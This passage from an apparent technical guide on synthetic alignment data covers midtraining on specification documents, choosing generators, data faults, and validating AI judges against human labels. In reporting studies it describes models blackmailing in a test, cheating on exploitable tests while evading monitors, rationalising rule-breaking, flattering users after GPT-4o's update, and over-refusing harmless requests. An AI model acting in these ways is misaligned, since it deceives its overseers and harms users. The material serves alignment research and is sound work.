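Training on synthetic documents about the specification is more like pre-training. A generator writes blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories that mention the rules and the reasons for them, and the model learns to predict this text word by word. The developer then fine-tunes the model on conversations as usual. Some researchers call the document stage midtraining because it falls between pre-training and post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification of bare rules with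 one that also explains the values behind them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules as an excuse for breaking them.

To build Anthropic's document corpus, Kutasov and colleagues had a model propose a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some fiction, cut the rate of blackmail in the test from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut it from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The stories did not deal with blackmail, and many showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well while a narrator explained its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of the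 stories matters, and think that any fiction about kind and ethical AI might work.

Those results took about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice data and left more misbehaviour. However, the document experiments started from models without full safety training, which misbehaved far more to begin with, so the comparison is unfair to the documents. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less when trained on documents than when trained on the same material rewritten as questions and answers. They suspect that a model which has to answer questions about unfamiliar facts learns, in part, that assistants make things up.

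It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model concern for animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% on their 26-question test, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. The document model had also trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may not explain the difference. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning. However, their corpus was about 60 times larger, and the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

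The timing of the generated data may also matter. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a generator to write short first-person comments based on a constitution, then inserted them into about 10% of the documents in a pre-training corpus. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with the comments from the beginning followed the constitution more closely, and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models given the same comments only in the final stage of pre-training. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was 19 percentage points, up from about 4 in a smaller experiment. Adding the comments in the final stage was enough to make models resist attempts to extract harmful answers. Few teams can add them from the beginning, because that requires training a model from scratch.

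To test whether any large body of thoughtful, well-written text would improve behaviour, Lowet and Kurzeja ran nearly the same pipeline on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Training on the handbook's corpus made the model easier to exploit, so the benefit evidently came from the content of the constitution.

Documents work best when a specification is long, gives reasons, and has to cover situations nobody has listed. Version 1 of the specification for the tenants' assistant has two rules and covers a narrow field. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the target situations when the problem is narrow, so the tenants' team can reasonably start with conversations and leave documents for later.

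### A combined pipeline, and what later rewards did to it

Khursheed and colleagues combined documents, filtered answers and a judge in one pipeline. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. They included the last two rules because the original model had neither preference, which made the effect of training easy to measure.

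Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents that described the rules in various settings. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote questions to which a rule applied. gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its prompt, along with a request to consider it while reasoning. The researchers kept the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer were consistent with the constitution, mixed in mathematics and coding problems, and trained without the constitution in the prompt. In a final reinforcement learning stage, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

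The trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also gamed fewer of the short written tasks whose prompts reveal how a grader will score the answer. However, two of the three versions did somewhat worse than the original model on a test of harmful actions by autonomous agents. Lying fell after fine-tuning but returned almost to its original level after the reinforcement learning.

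The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they caught up by 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase, but they still reached 65%. In a second experiment, on coding tasks with exploitable tests, the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. On short written tasks unlike the coding ones, they still cheated only about half as often as the original model, so some of the earlier training did survive.

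Training on the constitution also changed how the models broke it. In 92% of their harmful answers to the mathematics problems, the constitution-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. On one of the two coding benchmarks, automated monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats.

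Explaining the rules made little difference in these experiments. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them all from loyalty to America. Models trained on the three constitutions behaved similarly. This result fits poorly with the findings of Li and colleagues, but it is weak evidence against them because it comes from one 20-billion-parameter model, with one training run per constitution. National loyalty is also a strained reason for being honest. The strongest result from Kutasov and colleagues concerns reasons given in the answers rather than in the constitution.

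The rewards in these experiments were deliberately artificial, but the tenants' team could easily create a milder version by accident. Its users dislike referrals, so if the team later trains on their thumbs-up ratings, the assistant will be rewarded for giving opinions on individual cases and may come to treat "do i get it back" as a general question about deposits. Adding some specification-based rewards to that training might not help unless they cover the same kind of conversation. When Khursheed and colleagues added constitution questions to the coding experiment, including some about gaming a metric, the models cheated just as much.

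### Choosing the generator

A student model can learn less from a stronger generator if the generator's answers are very different from what the student would write, so the strongest model that the budget and licences allow is not always the best choice. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on existing demonstrations that a larger model had rewritten in its own words. They threw away any rewrite that changed the correct answer. The scores in the table are averages over three students, and the compute figures are in units of 10^15 calculations.

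| Generator | Chemistry score | Tool-use score | Correct rewrites, tool use | Compute, chemistry | Compute, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 55.7 | 84.1% | 13.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.1 | 60.1 | 81.8% | 36.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.1 | 50.5 | 95.8% | 70.0 | 142.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.8 | 56.0 | 99.3% | 148.2 | 167.9 |

On average, the two generators from the student's own family gave better results on both tasks, and used 76.9% less compute for chemistry and 62.9% less for tool use. They did so even though they made many more mistakes on the tool-use rewrites. In individual comparisons, however, Qwen3.5-27B beat Qwen2.5-14B at chemistry, and Gemma-4-31B was slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B at tool use.

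This is likely because the student already assigns high probability to text from a close relative, so training has less to change. In a separate experiment with 23 mathematics datasets, Koh and colleagues found that the more training changed a model's probabilities, the more of its other skills the model lost. Before choosing a generator, a team can roughly check for this by collecting a few hundred answers from each candidate and calculating the average −log P(response | prompt) under the student. Among generators that write acceptable answers, the one with the lowest average is probably the best choice.

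However, these students were small, and a program could check the answer in every demonstration. There is no answer key for behaviour such as tactfully referring someone to a lawyer. Koh and colleagues did not test whether a generator closely related to the student is also better for teaching behaviour from a specification. A generator from the student's model family may also pass on traits that no reader could detect in the text.

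When the data is meant to teach a behaviour, the generator's own behaviour can matter more than its general ability. Kutasov and colleagues generated their advice data with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Minder and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after people had reviewed samples, calibrated a judge and adjusted the instructions for each candidate separately.

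Brazilek and Tidmarsh found large differences between generators given the same templates. A model trained on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on their test of concern for animals, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 documents and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast documents. They suggest that models built for broad instruction-following write better data of this type. But they trained only one model per generator, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the test, and may have favoured the model trained on its own documents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for choosing Gemini, though it is a good reason to try several generators.

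For the tenants' team, a sensible trial would have each candidate model answer the same 200 prompts. A lawyer could then read the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

### How much post-training data is synthetic

Developers disclose the size of individual synthetic datasets more readily than the share of post-training they account for. Nvidia is an exception, reporting in its 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B that over 98% of the model's alignment data was synthetic. For Olmo 3, the published counts allow only a partial calculation, which shows that GPT-4.1 judged 48% of the preference pairs. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they give token counts for particular datasets and no total.

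The published percentage of synthetic data in a dataset depends on whether the developer counts prompts or responses. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations. A model wrote every response, but 90% of the prompts were human prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### How generated data goes wrong

Repetition is the easiest fault to find in generated data. Guo and colleagues gave a generator one sample algebra question, about the degree of a polynomial, and the new questions they show were all about the degree of a polynomial. They got more variety by first asking the model to describe the general pattern of the task, then supplying that description with the sample. But the questions can then vary too much. One of the new "algebra" questions was about the characteristic classes of principal bundles, a topic from advanced geometry. A tenancy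 generator pushed for variety could similarly drift into commercial leases and boundary disputes, so someone has to check that the varied prompts still fall under the specification.

Counting the most common openings and names will reveal much of the repetition. In Anthropic's data, too many system prompts began with "You are", and Kutasov and colleagues eventually banned a list of names that included Chen, Sarah and Emily. They also found system prompts that described tools or information the model didn't have, and the model then tended to reject the premise instead of dealing with the dilemma. In the tenants' case, the equivalent is a message that refers to "the attached lease" when there is no attachment. If the team doesn't remove such prompts, the assistant learns to complain about missing files.

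A gap in coverage is harder to see because no example in the data reveals it. The simplest check is to tag every prompt with the rule it tests and count the tags. That can still miss a gap, since a rule may have thousands of examples in one setting and none in another. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's misbehaviour to this kind of gap. Most of its safety data were ordinary chats, and the model behaved worse when working as an agent with tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats improved its behaviour, although the model never needed the tools. The tenants' team should therefore count the examples of each rule in each setting, with separate rows for long conversations, pasted letters and questions in a second language.

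Data can also lack examples where the trained behaviour would be a mistake. If every message that mentions a landlord ends in a referral, the assistant may start referring people who only want a definition. Lowet and Kurzeja saw a similar effect when the versions of their trained weights that best resisted attacks also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Pairs of near-identical prompts, where a rule applies to one but not the other, help the model learn the boundary. The mathematics experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, though designed to teach bad behaviour, shows how sharp that boundary can be. Each harmful request appeared once in plain words and once as a mathematics problem, with opposite rewards. The original model learned to answer most of the mathematical versions but still refused almost all of the plain ones. For the tenants' assistant, the team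 can pair "do i get it back" with "when does a landlord have to return a deposit?", where a referral would be a mistake.

Preference pairs can use bad examples as the rejected responses. But a synthetic document that shows the model confidently predicting that the tenant will win could teach it that this is how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues therefore told their generator never to show Claude acting against the constitution.

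Finally, a response written with the specification in view may repeat its wording. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample whose hidden instructions described the model as "deeply opposed to deception", and the response says that it is "explicitly opposed to deception". Once the instructions are removed, nothing in the conversation prompts that statement. The equivalent in the tenants' example would be "under rule 2, I must refer you to a lawyer", addressed to someone who has never seen rule 2. Searching for rule numbers, the word "guidelines" and any run of five or six words shared with the specification will find most cases. In deliberative alignment the model is supposed to cite the rules in its reasoning, so the search should cover only the final answer.

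A model can also recite a specification without following it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less, so the training had changed more than recall. But the answers still differed depending on whether the question was worded "what does Claude think" or "what do you think", even in Claude Opus 4.5. The tenants' team can check its own assistant by asking for its policy on individual cases and then, in a new conversation, sending it the message about the dirty kitchen.

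## Checking model labels against human labels

If the judge in a synthetic pipeline misapplies a rule, it repeats the mistake across thousands of examples. It might accept "your landlord probably can't charge you for this" as general information, although version 1 of the tenants' specification forbids any opinion on an individual case. The team can catch these mistakes before training by comparing a sample of the judge's labels with careful human labels. People make mistakes too, so the team also has to measure how much the human labellers agree with one another.

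### Building a gold set

A random sample of the tenants' 10,000 pairs would be mostly easy ones, so the team would learn little about how the judge handles hard ones. The team can instead divide the pairs into groups and sample from each. Suppose it takes 250 pairs where a referral is the better answer and 250 where a direct answer is better. In each half, 150 pairs are ordinary and 100 are borderline, such as those where a tenant asks on behalf of a friend. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when users disagree with them, used a similar design. An expert labelled 320 responses, sampled to cover different models, tasks and kinds of disagreement. The tenants' sample of 500 pairs is close in size to the 518-item gold set for OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

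Borderline pairs are now more common in the gold set than in the full dataset, so the team has to correct for that. Say the judge mislabels 5% of ordinary pairs and 30% of borderline pairs. Its error rate on the gold set, where 40% of pairs are borderline, is 15%. If 10% of the full dataset is borderline, its error rate there is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

At least two people who know the subject should label each pair, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. It helps if the team can vet them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local students got 80.8% of labels right, more than the crowdworkers who claimed expertise. The students also cost less, at about $69 per 100 examples, because Hartmann had to discard so much of the crowdworkers' work. Two tenancy lawyers are the obvious choice for the tenants' gold set. At $6 to $15 per label, they would cost $6,000 to $15,000, twice the earlier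 estimate, which assumed one label per pair. To save money, the second lawyer could label only part of the set, as the second expert did with 100 of the 320 responses.

The lawyers should work from the same written instructions as the judge and see the two answers in random order. They should say which answer follows the specification, not which one they prefer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels often have no true answer, because annotators can legitimately want different things. A specification removes only some of this ambiguity.

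Where their labels differ, the lawyers can compare the reasons they wrote down. If they still disagree, a third lawyer can decide. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, recommended clear guidelines and written reasons. Some disagreements will come from gaps in the specification. If the lawyers can't agree on whether a friend's deposit is an individual case, for example, the team should clarify the rule and have them relabel the pairs it affects. The team should also keep the original labels so it can calculate how often the lawyers agreed at first.

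The team has to hold back part of the gold set while it tunes the judge, because a judge will tend to do better on the pairs that shaped its prompt than on new ones. Developers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and rewriting its instructions, and some put labelled examples into the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, gave its judges the guideline written for human annotators, plus up to eight examples from a gold set. The tenants' team might use 200 pairs for tuning and keep 300, half from each group, for one final test. If it then revises the prompt in response to the results, it needs new pairs for the next test.

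### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportion of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

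This worked example uses figures from Banerjee and colleagues. Two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons for helpfulness and 50 for summarisation, choosing between a trained model's response and a reference response. The model gpt-oss-20b judged the same comparisons with the same instructions. The last row of the table comes from a separate, much larger set of comparisons.

| Who is compared | Helpfulness: agreement (kappa) | Summarisation: agreement (kappa) |
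|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| Judge and another judge, Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

On helpfulness, the first person and the judge agreed on 36 of 50 items, or 72%, with a kappa of 0.43. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (0.72 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.51. Two labellers choosing at random, who each picked the trained model's response 57% of the time, would agree about that often, because 0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 0.51. Chance therefore accounts for 51 of the 72 percentage points of agreement. The kappa is the remaining 21 points divided by the 49 points of possible agreement beyond chance.

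Kappa matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of answers comply with a rule, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the lawyers 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. The effect is milder in the last row of the table, where the two judges agreed on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons but their kappa is almost the same as the one for 72% agreement. Chance agreement between them must have been around 70%, probably because the trained models won most of those comparisons.

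According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a common standard for strong agreement is a kappa of at least 0.60, though many texts set it at 0.80. No pairing in the table reaches 0.60, including that of the two people. Kappa can be low just because the labels are lopsided, so it's best to report it next to raw agreement. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, adds a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, making it equal to 2 × raw agreement − 1. Raw agreement of 72% gives 0.44, almost the same as the ordinary kappa, because the labels were fairly balanced.

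### How many items are enough

Fifty items are too few for firm conclusions. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 72% of 50 items, this is 12.4 percentage points, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. The margin on the kappa of 0.43 is about 0.25 either way. These data can't show whether the first person agrees more often with the second person (40 items) or with the judge (36 items).

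The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it to about 6 points takes 200 items, and halving it again takes 800. On the tenants' 300 held-back pairs, an agreement rate of 90% would have a margin of about 3 points.

Each rule needs enough items of its own, because an average can hide a rule that the judge misapplies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their average kappa against a human consensus was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 for individual criteria. If the tenants' gold set has only 30 pairs about friends and relatives, an 80% agreement rate on those pairs is uncertain by 14 points either way.

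The direction of the errors matters too. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common mistake was to accept something that people had marked wrong. Two rates describe this kind of bias. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two rates distort a result:

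share passed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a set in which half the answers are good will appear to be 60% good. If the team knows both rates from its gold set, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction needs a fair number of human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. That is a favourable case, in which nearly every answer is bad. If half the answers are good, the same 200 labels give an interval about 18 points wide under their formula.

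The two rates can also change with the model whose answers the judge is reading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured them on multiple-choice questions and summarised them as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with the rates from one of them could even make the worse model look better. The problem doesn't always arise, since another judge scored nearly the same on both models' answers to mathematics questions. But if the tenants' team switches generators, it can't assume that the old check still applies.

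### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

The judge in the agreement table measured the trained models' win rates, while Qwen-3-32B labelled the training data. For Qwen-3-32B, Banerjee and colleagues report only how often its votes matched its own majority vote, which was 91.9% for helpfulness and 88.1% for summarisation.

Such high self-consistency shows that another round of voting would probably produce the same label. It doesn't show that the label is correct, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is also perfectly consistent. Voting removes only random errors. If each vote had an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of 32 would be right about 99% of the time. But votes from one model are not independent in this way, because a judge that applies the wrong definition of an individual case will do so in most of its 32 votes.

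Agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because models often learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* treats agreement between models as a measure of consistency, not accuracy.

### When the people disagree

Researchers often accept a model judge if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Recent papers mostly report that their judges come close to this standard. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared three judges with five experts.

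| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a disputed claim (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Rule violations by chatbots (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Exam answers (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| Validity of a proposed scientific law (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.82 |

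Each team needed its judge to pass and would probably have changed a failing one before publishing, so the table may overstate how well judges in general agree with people. The standard is also easy to meet when people disagree a lot. On summarisation, the two people in Banerjee and colleagues' test agreed on only 60% of items, and the judge agreed with each of them more often than that.

With only two possible labels, the disagreement also limits any judge's score. If two people differ on an item, the judge matches exactly one of them. When people agree on 60% of items, even a perfect judge can match them only 80% of the time on average (60% plus half of the remaining 40%).

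The same reasoning gives the judge's match rate on the items where the two people agreed, assuming there were no ties. On summarisation, the judge matched the first person on 39 items and the second on 33, for 72 matches in total. It must have matched exactly one person on each of the 20 disputed items, which leaves 52 matches on the 30 items where they agreed. Each of those items counts twice, so the judge matched both people on 26 of the 30 (87%). On helpfulness, the same calculation gives 32 of 40 (80%). The judge may have been slightly better at summarisation, even though the two people agreed less often on it, but the samples are too small to be sure.

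For the tenants' team, the settled labels are a better standard than either lawyer's first answers. The team should report the judge's results separately for the pairs on which the lawyers agreed at once and the pairs they had to discuss, because a mistake on the first kind is much more worrying.

### Errors in human labels

Two people can also agree because they share a bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate model answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A crowdworker who doesn't know the tenants' specification might therefore mark down a correct referral, because it looks like a refusal, and overlook a false statement about deposits.

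The researchers then instructed models to answer in different styles and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them and the crowdworkers noticed fewer. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because in an earlier test with the same set-up, crowdworkers gave lower ratings to answers taken from a different question over 97% of the time. The exact rates come from 2023 models and a few dozen expert-checked answers per style, so they may not apply to current models. The bias would still matter for the tenants' assistant, because the answer that version 1 forbids is often a confident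 opinion.

Hosking and colleagues also found that people who first looked for specific errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely. To use this effect, the lawyers can complete a short checklist (Is this an individual case? Does the answer predict an outcome?) before they choose the better answer.

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, found that training a model on preferences can lead it to flatter users at the expense of the truth. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes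 that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway. It started to withdraw the update four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both documents are the company's own early accounts, and neither separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

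The ratings may well have accurately recorded what users liked, but this differed from what OpenAI's specification required, because the specification discourages flattery. A larger trial with the same question would probably have given the same misleading result.

Finally, some human labels may come from a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdworkers to collect written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed responses written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites earlier studies, which estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use models to write text. In one of those studies, 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using models for open-ended questions.

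These figures concern written answers, and the rate for simple labels could be quite different. Chatbot use is harder to detect in labels because they have no writing style. The main remaining sign is speed, which 28 of the 44 researchers had used. If annotators paste the pairs into a chatbot, the gold set measures how well one model agrees with another, and the judge will look better than it is. The tenants' team can reduce the risk by hiring lawyers it knows, asking for a short reason with each label and discussing a few of the pairs with them afterwards.

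### Sending human labels where they help most

A team can use human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong or to correct its mistakes. Measuring requires a representative sample of the dataset, but for corrections the team should look where mistakes are likely. In the earlier example, the judge was wrong on 30% of borderline pairs and 5% of ordinary ones, which adds up to 750 mistakes in 10,000 pairs. A lawyer who relabelled all 1,000 borderline pairs could fix up to 300 of them for $6,000 to $15,000. Fixing the other 450 would mean relabelling the 9,000 ordinary pairs for $54,000 to $135,000.

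The judge's votes are a cheap way to find doubtful pairs. Banerjee and colleagues discarded the 754 helpfulness pairs on which the 32 votes were tied. At the same rate, the tenants' dataset would have about 70 ties, which a lawyer could settle for roughly $400 to $1,100. The team could then send the lawyer pairs with close votes until its budget runs out. *CoAnnotating*, a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, also used uncertainty to divide items between people and models.

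This method can't find mistakes that the judge makes confidently. A second judge from another model family will catch some of them. On helpfulness, the two judges in the agreement table differed on 16% of comparisons, and at that rate they would differ on 1,600 of the tenants' pairs. Mistakes that both judges make will show up only if people label a random sample of the pairs the judges agree on, so the team should reserve some of its human labels for that sample.

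A more ambitious approach chooses items by their effect on the trained model. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues collected both human and model labels for the same preference pairs. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if it learned from a given mixture of the two, then sent items to people or models according to the mixture with the best prediction. These mixtures gave better reward models than either source alone. The method first needs a sizeable set of pairs with both kinds of label, which makes it less attractive for a single dataset of 10,000 items. The comparison of trained models covers splitting a budget between the two sources without regard to the individual items.

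More recent work adds a third option, letting the model think for longer. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels e-commerce data according to written rules. It estimates which items a model can label directly, which need extra reasoning, and which should go to a person because neither method would be reliable. It also tracks results for each rule, so the operators can see where a rule or a prompt needs work. The paper evaluates the system on only one company's workflow and treats human review as correct, although it acknowledges that reviewers can disagree, especially about subjective rules. For the tenants' assistant, a definition of a deposit might need only a direct label, a question that turns personal in its second message might need reasoning, and an ambiguous question about a friend might need a lawyer.

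The same principle applies when the aim is to measure the judge. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for example ten good and ten bad answers, to see which kind the judge gets wrong more often. They then divide the remaining human labels between good and bad answers to make the final estimate as precise as possible. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, about 60% of the labels should go to bad answers.

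### A checking procedure for the tenants' assistant

The two lawyers first label all 500 pairs, and the team checks their agreement before looking at the judge's labels. It then settles the disagreements and tunes the judge on 200 pairs. Before running the judge on the 300 held-back pairs, the team writes down what result would count as a failure, because any result is easy to excuse afterwards.

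The held-back set contains 150 pairs where a referral is right and 150 where a direct answer is right. If the judge is equally reliable on both, its mistakes should split about evenly. With 30 mistakes in total, a split of 21 to 9 or worse would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Such a split would suggest that the judge favours either confident answers or referrals. Biased labels can do more damage than labels with scattered mistakes, because the assistant can learn the bias as a rule.

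If the judge passes, the team trains a trial version of the assistant on about 1,000 pairs and lets the lawyers talk to it freely. This costs little and may reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a patronising tone towards tenants who write in broken English.

The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, and a team whose assistant could cause more harm should set stricter ones.

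| Result that should stop training | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Kappa between the two lawyers is below 0.6 | Clarify the specification and relabel. The judge's score means little until the lawyers agree. |
| The judge matches fewer than 90% of the settled labels on ordinary pairs | Rewrite its instructions or try a stronger judge, then test it on new pairs. |
| The mistakes fall mostly on one side, such as 21 of 30 | Read them together, find the shared cause and relabel the pairs it affects. |
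| One rule or type of prompt does much worse than the rest | Send those pairs to the lawyers, or leave them out. |
| The judge, the generator or the specification has changed since the test | Repeat the test on pairs from the new pipeline. |
| The lawyers dislike something in the trial version that no test measures | Write a test for it, even if every other number looks good. |

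## Comparing models trained on human and synthetic data

A judge that passes its checks produces usable labels, but the tenants' team still has to find out whether training on synthetic pairs produces as good an assistant as training on human ones. The team could train one model on 10,000 human pairs and another on 10,000 synthetic pairs, to see which kind is more useful per pair, or it could spend the same budget on each kind and compare the resulting models. The results can differ, because synthetic pairs that are less useful individually can still produce a better assistant if the team can afford many more of them.

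### The same number of examples

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. They took existing human preference datasets and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to guide reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Both reward models were trained on the same prompts and responses, so only the labels differed.

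Human raters then ranked the summaries and the helpful answers, and marked each answer in the third task as harmless or harmful. Both kinds of feedback made responses longer, which raters may favour, so the researchers also estimated what the results would be at equal length.

| Measure | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
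| The same, at equal length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, at equal length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, at equal length | 64% | 78% | 91% |

When raters directly compared a model trained with AI feedback to one trained with human feedback, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical side of the field, cites this work as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on such tasks.

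The clear advantage on harmlessness is harder to interpret. A model that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, and the raters did not score the same answers for helpfulness. The AI labels agreed with the human ones on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs, so the two reward models learned from quite different labels. Lee and colleagues don't establish why the AI labels worked better, though the human labels may have been noisier.

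A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the final result. On all three tasks, reward models trained on human labels predicted new human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, for example), but the models trained with them were no better. The accuracy of the labels may be a better guide. In a separate test on summaries, the researchers trained two models with AI labels from different prompts, and the model whose labels agreed more with people won more often. This is only one comparison, but it supports checking a judge's labels against a gold set before training.

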